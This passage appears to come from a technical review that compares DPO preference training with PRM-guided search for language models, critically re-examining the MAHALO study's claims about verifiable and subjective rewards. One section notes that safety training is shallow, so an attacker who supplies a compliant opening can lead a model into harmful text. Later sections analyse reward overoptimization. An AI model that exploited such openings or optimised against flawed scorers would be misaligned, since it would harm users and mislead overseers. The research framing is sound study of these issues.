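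Berdoz and colleagues use the discarded information to choose each token. Their method compares the token probabilities before and after DPO training (the subject of the next heading). Among the tokens that are reasonably likely under the trained model, it picks the one whose probability training increased most. For one Llama model on UltraFeedback, a collection of preference data, DPO alone raised the average reward from 0.58 to 0.68 when the model always chose its most probable token. Their method reached 2.21 with the same two sets of weights. Evidently, much of what the model had learned about preferences was in its weights but did not show in its ordinary answers.

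### Reading the DPO loss

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) aims at the same π* but needs neither a separate reward model nor any sampling during training. Rafailov and colleagues solved the formula for π* to get the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

They combined this with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard account of choices between two options. It puts the probability that a person prefers answer y_w to answer y_l at σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Z(x), which would be very expensive to compute, is the same for both answers and cancels. The loss that remains is

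L = −E[log σ(β log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)))].

Let y_w be a reply that suggests a private talk with the brother and y_l one that assumes he is acting in bad faith. The first term inside σ measures how much more probable training has made y_w than it was under the reference model, and the second measures the same for y_l. Their difference is the policy's implicit estimate of how much better y_w is, and σ turns it into a predicted probability that a person would prefer y_w. The −log penalises low probabilities.

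Before training, both terms are zero, so the prediction is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred reply and halves that of the rejected one, then with β = 0.1 the prediction rises to 0.53 and the loss falls to 0.63. Each pair's gradient is weighted by σ(implicit reward of y_l − implicit reward of y_w), so the pairs that the policy ranks wrongly get the most weight. Rafailov and colleagues found that leaving out this weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

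The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two terms. If the preferred reply becomes half as probable and the rejected one a tenth as probable, the loss is 0.62, lower than in the example where the preferred reply became more probable. So DPO can raise the probability of good answers, but its loss doesn't require it.

### What "representation shaping" means

Before each token, a language model converts the prompt and the text so far into a *hidden state* h, a list of numbers (1,024 of them in GPT-2 medium, a small early model). An output matrix W converts h into a score for every possible next token. Finetuning usually changes both W and the earlier layers that compute h. Because the same layers process every prompt, a training pair about the brother's debt can also change h for a question about a flatmate's unpaid rent. This change in h is called *representation shaping*. Search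 never changes h for a given text because it leaves the weights fixed.

Shen and colleagues give each objective its own output matrix on top of shared layers, so one objective can affect another only through their output, h. But almost any finetuning shapes representations in this sense. The change in h would explain why training should do better on subjective rewards only if it were useful, for example if it sharpened the features that distinguish an honest reply from a flattering one. A more modest possibility is that training shifts h by about the same amount in the same direction everywhere.

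*MetaSteer* (2026) states this possibility as a formula, h_DPO ≈ h₀ + αd*, where the direction d* is roughly fixed. The gap between the log-probabilities of two candidate next tokens is a linear function of h, so a single direction widens it fastest. The paper acknowledges that this direction depends on the two tokens, so different training pairs needn't share one, and that for whole answers the formula is exact only where the two answers first differ.

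### Small shifts across the whole network

The best-studied case is toxicity. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, first looked for toxic features inside GPT-2 medium. They trained a simple classifier on the model's hidden states, and it separated toxic from non-toxic comments with 94% accuracy. They then searched for neurons that push the hidden state in the classifier's toxic direction. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the hidden state, scaled by how active the neuron is, and some of these vectors promoted insults and swear words.

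Next they trained the model with DPO on pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. The weights barely changed. Each set had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its earlier version (1 means the same direction), and the toxic vectors were still there. Small changes in earlier layers added up to a shift in the hidden state, which now activated the toxic neurons less. Toxicity returned to 0.458 when the team made just seven of these neurons ten times as sensitive, so DPO had bypassed the model's ability to write toxic text without removing it.

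In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej, Lee and colleagues (2024) found this explanation incomplete. They repeated the training on four models. Then, in the original models, they set one group of neurons at a time to its average activity after DPO and left everything else unchanged. If quieter toxic neurons explained the effect, changing only those neurons should have reproduced most of it.

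| Model | Toxicity before DPO | After DPO | Only the 256 most toxic neurons changed | Four larger groups changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

The most toxic neurons accounted for only 2.5% to 24% of the reduction. The rest came from small shifts in activity across all the neurons. Between 52% and 58% of the neurons moved the hidden state away from toxicity, and the others moved it towards toxicity. The four larger groups consist of neurons that moved it away. Changing these groups together worked better than DPO in two models and slightly worse in the other two. The vectors that the neurons add had again hardly changed, with a cosine similarity of 0.99.

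Yang and colleagues also found they could get the effect without training, by adjusting neurons according to whether their vectors pointed towards or away from toxicity. One setting brought Llama's toxicity down to 0.183, though the adjusted model reproduced ordinary Wikipedia text less well than the DPO model did. So for a simple quality like toxicity, developers can change the hidden state while the model is in use to imitate what training does to it. Because this changes the text the model writes instead of choosing among samples, it isn't search either.

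*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) represents a change in behaviour as a direction, found by subtracting the average hidden state on the old response from the average on the new one. Taking both averages from the earlier model gave nearly the same direction as taking the new response's average from the DPO-trained model, with cosine similarities of 0.89 to 0.96. This suggests that training changed the hidden features little, but both calculations compare the same two texts, which alone would make the results similar.

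*The Value Axis* (2026) found a clearer internal change along a direction in the hidden state that seems to encode whether the model is on the right track. DPO training to prefer a particular word made this axis more likely to rank that word highest in 44 of 50 models, by 15.2 percentage points on average. So preference training can change how a model internally rates an option as well as how often it picks it. But pushing the hidden states of the options in a prompt along this axis didn't make the model choose them more often, so the axis may not be what drives the choice.

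### How far into an answer the change reaches

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) found that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer. A trained model opens with a refusal, and the rest follows from that. If an attacker supplies a compliant opening, the model may go on to write the harmful text. The paper connects this with the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, which holds that finetuning mainly brings out abilities the model already has. If that were generally true, finetuning would do something quite close to selection, but without needing extra samples for each answer.

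The opening words are not all that matters, though. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of a response and examined the model's hidden state there. The further the response had gone, the more easily a simple classifier could use that state to tell harmful from harmless text, even where the model's output no longer reflected the difference.

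How far into a response finetuning takes effect also depends on the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard DPO with a staged version and measured how much each suppressed the tokens of 200 unsafe responses. In all three models tested, total suppression over the response was about three times as large with staged training. Between tokens 20 and 100, suppression averaged 9.0 with staged training and 3.3 with standard DPO. The shallow effect therefore seems to be due more to the standard method than to a limit of preference training.

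This evidence supports a weak form of Shen and colleagues' explanation. Preference training does alter shared features, usually by small shifts across the whole network, and small shifts can change behaviour greatly. But the experiments concern toxicity, refusals and single words, and none shows that training for helpfulness gives a model better features for honesty or lets it give an answer it could not give before. Refusals are easy for a model to write, so training only has to make them more probable, whereas good advice about the brother's debt has to stay good to the last sentence.

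### When judging is easier than writing

DPO learns directly from preference pairs, while the older method trains a reward model on the same pairs and then uses it to train the policy. The extra step should bring no benefit, because a reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the pairs it learned from, and answers sampled from the policy add no new human judgments. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that both methods produce the same policy under ideal conditions, namely exact optimisation and a set of possible reward models that matches the set of possible policies.

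In practice the detour helps, and they designed an experiment to find out why. They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts. *Offline* DPO used the human preference pairs as they were. For *online* DPO, they sampled 25 summaries of each post from the policy, ranked them with a reward model trained on the same human pairs, and used the best and worst as a new training pair. Both methods used the same starting model, loss and other settings. In one set of runs, online DPO's win rate, as judged by GPT-4o, was 10 to 12 percentage points higher than offline DPO's, regardless of how much of the preference data they used.

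Swamy and colleagues then tested the obvious explanations:

- If extra samples made the optimisation easier, nearly tripling the training data with more prompts should have helped, but it made almost no difference.
- Online training might stay closer to the reference model, but both versions had the same penalty.
- Reward models might benefit more from varied data, but online training still helped when all the data came from one narrow source.
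- Reward models did judge unfamiliar summaries better than the scores implied by a DPO policy, but they were also better on familiar ones, which itself needed explaining.

The remaining explanation is a *generation–verification gap*, meaning that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A reward model can learn a fairly simple rule for what makes a summary good, which takes fewer examples than learning a complex one, and the second stage then only has to consider policies that are best under some simple rule. Offline DPO has to search all possible policies. A reward model can score just the finished summary, whereas DPO's implicit scores have to divide the credit among individual tokens, so DPO must learn how promising each next word is given everything that might follow, much like the value Q(s, a) in step-level search.

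In support of this, reward models much smaller than the policy selected summaries in best-of-N about as well as full-sized ones. Swamy and colleagues also predicted that online training would lose its advantage if judging became as hard as writing, and they tested this in two ways. First, they used two-word summaries, which need little planning, and online training beat offline DPO by at most about 1 percentage point. Second, they replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a human-written one. To predict this score, a reward model would in effect have to encode the human summary, and a policy that encoded it could simply output it. Online training gave no improvement here, even though the policy still had room to improve, since another round of offline DPO helped slightly.

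These are good tests because their results could have contradicted the hypothesis. But they cover only one task and fairly small models, and two-word summaries differ from full ones in other ways besides how hard they are to write.

The gain from training through a reward model depended on whether a model could learn to judge well from the available examples, not on whether the reward was verifiable. The gain was large for summary quality, which is a matter of opinion, but there was none for ROUGE-L, which is verifiable in the ordinary sense because a short program calculates it from a reference text. Best-of-N also depends on a model learning to judge well, so a generation–verification gap favours both search and reward-model training. Online DPO even begins with the same operation as best-of-25, but it then uses the winner and the loser to change the weights.

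## What did the study behind the claim measure?

Shen and colleagues compared training by offline DPO with search by PRM-guided decoding. Their training did not include the online step that had improved Swamy and colleagues' summaries. They call the combined system MAHALO, short for "Multi-Action-Head ALignment with PRM-guided DecOding". The *heads* are the separate output matrices, one for each quality.

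### Seven qualities and one answer key

The mathematics problems come from MATH. Shen and colleagues measured how often the final answer was right and how often the solution was *engaging*, which roughly means that it explains ideas intuitively and uses relatable examples. The general questions come from UltraFeedback, which has about 64,000 samples with separate ratings for helpfulness, honesty (whether the answer indicates any uncertainty) and truthfulness (whether its facts are right). The third collection, Socratic Mind, has 1,362 conversations, about eight turns long on average, in which an AI tutor teaches students Python by asking them questions. For these, Shen and colleagues again measured accuracy and engagement.

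The policy for mathematics and tutoring was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the policy for general questions was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

Only one of the seven grades, accuracy on MATH, came from an answer key. A large Qwen model judged whether solutions were engaging, and trained reward models graded helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness. For tutoring, a language model played the student and wrote the next message, and a trained PRM scored the result, so even accuracy in tutoring was a model's estimate. The claim about verifiable rewards therefore rests on a single verifiable reward, and any peculiarity of the MATH task could look like an effect of verifiability.

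### How they built the scorers

For mathematics accuracy, the team started from an existing scorer, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. They froze its weights and trained only a small network on top, called a value head, to predict

V = average over rollouts of (r + γⁿ⁻ᵗ z).

Here r is the existing PRM's score for step t, z is 1 if a completed solution reaches the right answer and 0 if it doesn't, and n is the number of the last step. The discount γ was 0.9, so success counts for less the more steps away it is. Suppose a step in the seating problem scores 0.8, and three of five completions reach the right answer, 72, after four more steps. The target is then 0.8 + 0.9⁴ × 0.6, or about 1.19 out of a possible 2. The target combines the two ideas of a good step from earlier, correctness and value.

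Engagement can't be checked against an answer key, but a judge can rate a finished solution. The team had the policy complete each partial solution eight times and labeled the latest step engaging if the judge approved more than four of the results. They collected 11,800 labels and trained a PRM that agreed with 92.5% of the labels in its evaluation set.

General answers have no clear steps, so the "PRMs" here are preference models. The team trained them on complete answers and then used them to score unfinished ones.

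The tutoring scorers are the least reliable. Students had rated their sessions from 0 to 6, and ratings of 4 or more counted as engaging. The team adjusted a GPT-4o judge on 80 conversations to predict whether students found a session engaging, but it was right on only 66% of another 80. The judge then labelled about 5,000 samples, and a PRM trained on those labels matched the judge 81% of the time. If the judge's errors and the PRM's errors are independent, the PRM's predictions match the students' ratings about 60% of the time (0.81 × 0.66 + 0.19 × 0.34).

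### Training with several heads

For each mathematics problem, the policy generated up to 30 solutions, and the team paired the first correct one with the first wrong one. About 12,000 problems gave 5,574 pairs, because problems that the policy always solved or always failed couldn't supply one. Another 7,930 pairs contrasted engaging and unengaging solutions. For general questions, each pair matched the highest-rated answer to a prompt with the lowest-rated one, which gave 50,800 to 59,200 pairs per quality. For tutoring, the PRMs picked the best and worst of five replies, which gave 1,000 pairs per quality.

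The team first finetuned each policy on good examples and then ran DPO with the new heads. All heads began as nearly identical copies of the model's original output matrix. Each pair trained the shared layers and the head for that pair's quality. The total loss is a weighted sum of one DPO loss per quality. When the model answers a user, developers can use a single head or take a weighted average of the heads' scores for each next token, with any weights they choose.

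The results suggest that most of the improvement came from changes to the shared layers. The accuracy head in mathematics never trained on engagement pairs, yet 86.7% of its solutions were engaging, almost as many as the engagement head's 88.4%. After the first round of finetuning, before DPO, 59.2% of solutions had been engaging. It is more likely that the engagement pairs changed the hidden states that both heads use, which fits the idea of representation shaping, than that the accuracy pairs increased engagement by accident. This also means that the heads hardly specialised. As the weight moved from one head to the other, accuracy stayed between 71.9% and 73.5%, a range not much wider than the variation between runs.

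### Searching with five candidates

The untrained policy generated five candidates for each step. A step ended at a blank line in mathematics and at the end of a sentence or paragraph in general answers. In tutoring, a step was a whole turn of the conversation, so the method was the same as best-of-5.

The placement of these boundaries mattered a good deal in mathematics, where accuracy was 79.9% with the default boundaries, 77.2% when a step ended every 128 tokens and 73.0% when it ended every 64. With 64-token steps, search made about nine choices per solution instead of the default seven, but it often had to judge half a sentence or half an equation, which lowered its accuracy to the level of training.

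### What each method gained

For each quality, the table shows the multi-head model's best result next to the result of search with that quality's scorer. All figures are averages over three runs, and the gains are calculated from the unrounded scores.

| Quality | Who graded it | Training | Gain | Search | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics accuracy | Answer key | 0.711 to 0.735 | 0.025 | 0.685 to 0.799 | 0.114 |
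| Helpfulness | Reward model | 0.580 to 0.639 | 0.059 | 0.575 to 0.671 | 0.096 |
| Honesty | Reward model | 0.304 to 0.369 | 0.065 | 0.304 to 0.469 | 0.166 |
| Truthfulness | Reward model | 0.189 to 0.248 | 0.059 | 0.190 to 0.330 | 0.139 |
| Mathematics engagement | Language-model judge | 0.501 to 0.884 | 0.383 | 0.513 to 0.719 | 0.205 |
| Tutoring accuracy | PRM | 0.656 to 0.701 | 0.045 | 0.637 to 0.713 | 0.076 |
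| Tutoring engagement | PRM | 0.322 to 0.451 | 0.129 | 0.341 to 0.466 | 0.126 |

Search improved mathematics accuracy much more than training did, as the claim says. But it also improved tutoring accuracy more, as well as helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness, which are the standard examples of subjective rewards. The two methods tied on tutoring engagement, and training was clearly better only on mathematics engagement.

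A weaker reading of the claim compares each method with itself across tasks. In a summary for lay readers, Shen and colleagues wrote that checkable goals "benefited especially from search" and that subjective goals benefited from multi-goal training. The statement about training fits the table, since training gained more on every subjective quality than on mathematics accuracy. The statement about search fits less well, because search also gained more on honesty, truthfulness and both kinds of engagement than on mathematics accuracy. These comparisons are also shaky because a gain of 0.1 in the share of correct answers isn't equivalent to a gain of 0.1 in a reward model's score.

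Dividing search's gain by training's gain within each row avoids most of this problem. Search gained 4.6 times as much as training on mathematics accuracy, 2.6 times as much on honesty, 2.4 on truthfulness and 1.6 on helpfulness. Search's relative advantage was therefore largest where the reward was verifiable, which is the strongest support for the claim in these numbers. But the mathematics ratio depends heavily on training's gain of 0.025, which is small enough for ordinary variation between runs to change the ratio a lot. The ratios also don't support choosing training over search for helpfulness, since search still gained more there.

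### Mathematics engagement

Engagement was the only quality on which training had clearly beaten search, and one extra sentence of instructions was enough for search to catch up. Shen and colleagues tried a system prompt that asked the policy for "intuitive explanations, relatable examples, and clear language", which were among the judge's criteria for engagement. With this prompt and no search or training, the share of engaging solutions rose from 0.513 to 0.701, nearly as much as search had achieved with the ordinary prompt. With the prompt and the engagement PRM together, it reached 0.903, slightly above the best trained model's 0.884.

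Another result makes training's lead harder to interpret. The trained model with an equal mix of heads scored 0.873 on engagement. Adding search guided by the engagement PRM lowered the score to 0.681 with the ordinary prompt and raised it to 0.906 with the engaging one. Choosing the most engaging of five candidates shouldn't make solutions so much less engaging. The 0.873 may also have come from the engaging prompt, in which case the fair starting point for training is 0.701 and its gain is about half as large as it looks. The published figures don't settle this, since the full results label the prompt for several of the search runs but for none of the training runs. Search for *accuracy* with the same trained model, also without a label, still gave 0.855 on engagement, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation unless that run used the engaging prompt too.

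It is much better established that training made the solutions more engaging in the first place. The Qwen judge had labelled the training pairs as well as grading the results, so Shen and colleagues repeated the grading with GPT-4o on 500 problems. GPT-4o called 84.2% of the base model's solutions engaging and 96.8% of the trained model's. For search, the figures were 81.1% and 89.9%. These gains, 12.6 and 8.7 percentage points, look small beside the original judge's 37 and 21. But GPT-4o was more generous to the base model, which left less room for improvement. A fairer measure is the share of unengaging solutions that each method eliminated:

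| Method | Original judge | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 75% | 80% |
| Search | 42% | 46% |

By this measure the two judges agree closely, and training keeps its lead.

Three people also rated solutions to 100 problems. They disagreed about the base model, calling 39%, 62% and 80% of its solutions engaging, but all three rated the trained model higher, at 68%, 91% and 94%. By majority vote, the share rose from 64% to 87%. The majority vote matched the Qwen judge's verdict on 77% of solutions, with a moderate Cohen's kappa of 0.45. The raters saw no solutions from search, so their ratings support the gain from training but can't confirm that it was larger than the gain from search.

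### The same models as guides and graders

Neither check covers helpfulness, honesty or truthfulness, where the grading is more of a problem. Shen and colleagues describe only one set of trained reward models for these qualities. They used models from that set to guide the search and report that trained reward models also produced the scores, so the same models probably did both. If so, the search selected sentences that scored well on the models used to grade it. Training had a milder form of this advantage, because the policy learned from the same kind of preference data as the reward models but not from their scores.

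The full results allow a partial correction because the team graded every search on all three qualities. A search guided by the honesty model, for example, also has a helpfulness score from a different model.

| Method | Helpfulness | Honesty | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search or training | 0.575 | 0.304 | 0.190 |
| Search guided by helpfulness | 0.671 | 0.405 | 0.279 |
| Search guided by honesty | 0.645 | 0.469 | 0.338 |
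| Search guided by truthfulness | 0.635 | 0.439 | 0.330 |
| Training, equal mix of heads | 0.639 | 0.369 | 0.248 |

In the three search rows, the diagonal holds the scores given by the same model that guided the search. Without those scores, search still clearly beat training on honesty and truthfulness, whichever other model guided it, and the two methods were about equal on helpfulness. So even when different models guide and grade the search, the results don't show that training helps more with subjective qualities.

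This correction is incomplete because the three reward models were trained on ratings of the same answers and started from the same kind of network. They probably share some mistakes, such as scoring long or confident answers too highly, and a search that exploits a shared mistake in one model would also raise the scores from the others. Measuring how much of search's gain is real would require an unrelated grader or human raters.

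It is less clear which model graded the tutoring replies. PRMs chose the training pairs, guided the search and did the grading. One part of the paper describes these PRMs as built on Llama-3.1-8B, but the discussion of evaluators mentions graders trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so the final grader may have been a separate model. Either way, the scorers agree so weakly with the students that a tie on tutoring engagement is weak evidence about whether students would find either tutor more engaging.

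### How much depends on the policy and the code

Different policies also answered the mathematics and general questions. In one experiment, Shen and colleagues removed this difference by training a single Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct model with five heads for all the mathematics and general-question qualities. Mathematics accuracy rose by 0.014 and engagement by 0.359. Of the three values, truthfulness rose by 0.020, but helpfulness and honesty each rose by only 0.006, less than accuracy did. Qwen started with higher scores than Llama had (0.446 on honesty, for instance, compared with 0.304), which may have left less for training to improve. The larger gains in the main results therefore seem to be partly due to the use of Llama.

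How the team implemented search mattered just as much. The usual implementation adds the chosen step to the prompt as text and has the policy read everything again after each choice. This can change how the text is split into tokens, which changes the probabilities for what comes next. Shen and colleagues instead carried forward the *key–value cache*, which stores the internal results the policy has already computed for the text so far. For general answers, the usual method lowered helpfulness from 0.580 to 0.469, even with only one candidate per step and no scorer. With the cache, helpfulness was 0.575.

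With the usual implementation, search guided by the helpfulness model reached 0.614, below training's 0.639. Search and training were level on truthfulness, and search was only slightly ahead on honesty. In mathematics, the two implementations gave almost the same accuracy, 79.7% and 79.9%. A team using the usual implementation would have found search far ahead on mathematics and behind on helpfulness. This pattern matches the claim, but a text-handling fault would have caused it, not the verifiability of the reward.

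### Why training gained so little in mathematics

The first difficulty is that the study measures the two methods' gains from different starting points. Training starts from ordinary generation, at 71.1% accuracy, and search starts from step-by-step generation without a scorer, at 68.5%. This difference of 2.5 percentage points is as large as training's gain. If both methods start from 71.1%, search gains 8.9 points instead of 11.4, which is still well above training's gain.

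Most of the small gain from training also came before DPO. Finetuning on good examples raised accuracy to 73.0%. The accuracy head reached 73.5% after DPO, but that increase is within the variation between runs. The equal mix of heads scored 72.5%, slightly below the finetuned model before DPO.

The main comparison included no mathematics model trained for accuracy alone. The multi-head model learned from both accuracy and engagement pairs, and the single-head DPO baseline learned from a pool of the two. The search, by contrast, optimized only for accuracy, which lowered engagement from 0.513 to 0.455. A fair test would compare the search with a model finetuned only for accuracy.

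The two methods also drew on different sources of knowledge. The accuracy pairs came from the policy's own solutions, marked with the answer key. The search used a PRM that another team had built from a model specialised in mathematics. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes how that team labelled steps by sampling eight completions from each, had a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters check the reasoning step by step, and discarded the cases where the two checks disagreed. The PRM therefore guided a policy with 7 billion parameters, at every step, with scores that reflected the judgment of a model ten times its size. Using the same PRM to choose the DPO pairs would show how much this mattered. If training then improved much more, the original gap came largely from the quality of the information and not from the choice between search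 and training.

On general questions, search and finetuning drew on more similar information, since the preference models and the DPO heads both learned from UltraFeedback. The ratio between their gains was also smaller than in mathematics, as one would expect if the outside PRM explains part of search's large advantage there.

Finally, offline DPO is only one way to train, and reinforcement learning on fresh solutions can make fuller use of an answer key. Shen and colleagues compare their method with PPO in an appendix, but they base the claim on their DPO results. Those results show that search with a strong PRM beat offline DPO, which is narrower than the claim that verifiable rewards favour search.

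### Unequal compute

Shen and colleagues did not give the two methods the same amount of computation. In search with five candidates, the policy writes about five times as much text for every answer, and a scorer has to read all of it. In a timing test on 50 MATH problems, guided decoding took 39.1 seconds and ordinary sampling took 9.7. Without the cache, they took 165.4 and 47.6 seconds. In a separate test, a trained model with two heads took 10.5 seconds, compared with 9.3 for a model with one.

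Training also takes a lot of compute, but earlier than search does. Writing up to 30 solutions to each of 12,000 problems means generating as many as 360,000 before DPO begins, and the value head needed separate completions. Whether training takes less compute than search overall depends on how many users the model will serve. In the quality comparison, though, the trained model got one attempt at each problem, while search got five at each step. In mathematics, the study could easily have narrowed this difference by having the trained model write five solutions and taking a majority vote.

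### Using both methods

When Shen and colleagues applied search to the trained model, mathematics accuracy was 0.800, almost the same as the 0.799 from search alone. But the solutions were far more engaging, scoring 0.855 instead of 0.455. Training therefore improved engagement with no visible loss of the accuracy that search provided. This is arguably the most useful result in the paper for a tutor that has to be right and also hold a student's attention.

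On general questions, the gains from search and training largely added up. With both, helpfulness reached 0.717 when the helpfulness model guided the search, and honesty reached 0.520 when the honesty model did. In each case, training added about 0.05 to the score from search alone, which was most of its gain without search. This supports the advice to use search on top of training for subjective qualities. It doesn't show that training should have priority, because search added more to the trained model than training added to search.

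The tutoring figures are inconsistent. In the main comparison, the trained model with accuracy-guided search scores 0.716 on accuracy, slightly above search alone. In the full results, the same combination scores 0.666, lower than either method alone. Its engagement scores are 0.542 and 0.515 respectively, both higher than either method alone.

### The noise test

Shen and colleagues also tested how much the search depends on a good scorer. At each choice, with probability p, the system ignored the PRM and picked a candidate at random. They report that search for accuracy in mathematics retained 94.9% of its performance at p = 0.5, which seems to suggest that the quality of the scorer hardly matters.

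The percentage is misleading because it counts accuracy that the policy would have had without any scorer. The test used the existing PRM's scores, with which search reached 0.763 (the value head was responsible for the higher figure of 0.799). Retaining 94.9% of 0.763 leaves 0.724. Search had started from 0.685, so the share of its gain that survived is

(0.724 − 0.685) / (0.763 − 0.685),

or about half. Picking at random every time is the same as ordinary generation, so even a system that never consulted the PRM would "retain" 89.8%. Recalculated in the same way, engagement keeps about 41% of its gain when half the choices are random, falling from 0.719 to roughly 0.60.

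About half the gain was lost when half the choices were random, as one would expect if every choice contributed equally. The difference between 50% and 41% is too small to show that noise reduces the gain less when the reward is verifiable. The starting score for engagement varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.054, a quarter of the gain from search.

The test also covers only the mildest kind of error, noise that is random rather than systematic in Egashira and colleagues' terms. When the system picks a step at random, it picks one the policy might have written anyway, so accuracy can't fall much below 0.685, however large p becomes. A PRM that consistently prefers a certain kind of wrong step could push accuracy lower.

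## What happens to each method when the reward is inaccurate?

Random reward errors, like those in the MAHALO noise test, waste part of a search but can't steer it towards particular wrong answers, as errors that favour those answers can. The damage depends on how strongly the system optimises for a high score, and on whether it does so at test time or during training.

### Yes-or-no scorers

The simplest search samples answers until the scorer accepts one and returns that one. Let p be the share of the policy's answers that are correct, t the rate at which the scorer accepts correct answers, and f the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. A fraction pt of all samples are correct and accepted, and a fraction (1 − p)f are wrong and accepted. The share of accepted answers that are correct is therefore

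pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

Suppose the policy solves the seating problem 20% of the time and the scorer accepts 90% of correct solutions. If the scorer also accepts 5% of wrong ones, about 82% of accepted answers are correct. If it accepts 30% of wrong ones, the figure drops to 43%. Drawing more samples makes the scorer more likely to accept something, but it doesn't make an accepted answer more likely to be correct.

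In *Inference Scaling fLaws*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) used this ceiling to argue against unlimited resampling. They studied programming problems whose unit tests miss some bugs. Weaker models, which solve fewer problems in one attempt, also tended to produce more wrong programs that passed the tests. A weak model with unlimited attempts therefore couldn't match one attempt from a sufficiently strong model. When they counted a wrong program as worse than no program, the best number of attempts was sometimes below ten.

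The formula is easier to use in terms of odds, because filtering multiplies the odds of a correct answer by t/f. In the example with 5% false positives, t/f is 18, so odds of 1 to 4 become 4.5 to 1. The earlier measure J, which equals t − f, can be a poor guide to how many accepted answers are correct. A scorer with t = 0.9 and f = 0.3 has a J of 0.60, and a stricter one with t = 0.5 and f = 0.02 has a J of 0.48. But the stricter scorer multiplies the odds by 25 instead of 3, so from the same starting odds, 86% of the answers it accepts are correct, compared with 43%. It needs more samples, about 8.6 per accepted answer instead of 2.4.

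In *ROC-n-reroll*, Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) extended the analysis to scorers that return a number. Any cut-off turns such a scorer into a yes-or-no scorer with its own t and f, and plotting t against f for every cut-off gives the ROC curve. They proved that the shape of this curve determines the accuracy of both filtering and best-of-N. With very many samples, only the answers with the highest scores matter, and a small trial rarely includes any, so results with few samples generally can't predict results with many.

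### When a higher score means a worse answer

Best-of-N changes how often each answer appears. The change has a simple formula if no two answers have the same score and each one is so rare that the samples almost never include it twice. Best-of-N returns a sampled answer only if the other N − 1 samples all score lower, so an answer that outscores a fraction u of the policy's samples appears N·uᴺ⁻¹ times as often as in ordinary sampling. With N = 16, an answer that outscores 99% of samples appears about 14 times as often, and a median answer almost never appears. No answer can become more than N times as frequent.

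Averaging the logarithm of this ratio over the answers that best-of-N returns gives its KL divergence from the reference model,

log N − (N − 1)/N.

This is very nearly exact under the same conditions, and in general it is an upper bound. It is about 1.8 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) at N = 16 and 5.9 at N = 1,000. Best-of-N never moves very far from the reference model by this measure, but even a small move can do harm.

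Suppose that 20% of the answers to a prompt are correct, 79% are wrong and score lower than the correct ones, and 1% are wrong but score highest. Best-of-N returns a correct answer if the samples include at least one correct answer and no overrated ones, which has probability 0.99ᴺ − 0.79ᴺ.

| Samples | Returns a correct answer | Returns an overrated answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1% |
| 4 | 57% | 4% |
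| 16 | 83% | 15% |
| 64 | 53% | 47% |
| 256 | 8% | 92% |

The average score rises in every row, so someone who watched only the score would keep adding samples. Results improve steadily up to 16 samples, with no sign of the decline that follows. A decline in results while the score keeps rising is called *reward overoptimization*.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) published the best-known measurements of optimisation against an inaccurate reward in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model as the true reward and trained smaller reward models on its labels. They then optimised a policy against the smaller models and tracked the gold score. The gold score followed d(a − b·d) for best-of-N and d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting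 policy, and a and b depend on the reward model and the method. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and then falls at an increasing rate.

The coefficients differ between the methods, and reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting policy to achieve a comparable gain. Distance in KL divergence is therefore not a fair scale for comparing them, and the slower growth of log d relative to d does not show that reinforcement learning tolerates a bad reward better. Both curves peak, so an inaccurate reward can harm either method.

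Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, stored 512 responses from each of three policies to each of the 1,319 test problems in GSM8K, a grade-school arithmetic dataset with an answer key. They scored the responses with OASST-RM-2.1, a reward model with 1.4 billion parameters. As N, the number of responses to choose from, grew, the average score of the selected response increased, while accuracy peaked and then fell. The task was highly verifiable, but the search selected responses by the reward model's scores rather than the answer key.

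The highest score among N samples rises predictably with N. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* examined 5,000 scores for each of two partly written solutions to a competition problem and found that the highest scores followed the upper tail of a normal distribution. For such scores, the expected maximum is μ + σE(N), where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the fitted distribution and E(N) is the expected maximum of N standard normal draws. E(N) is 1.54 for 10 samples, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000, whether or not the scorer measures anything useful.

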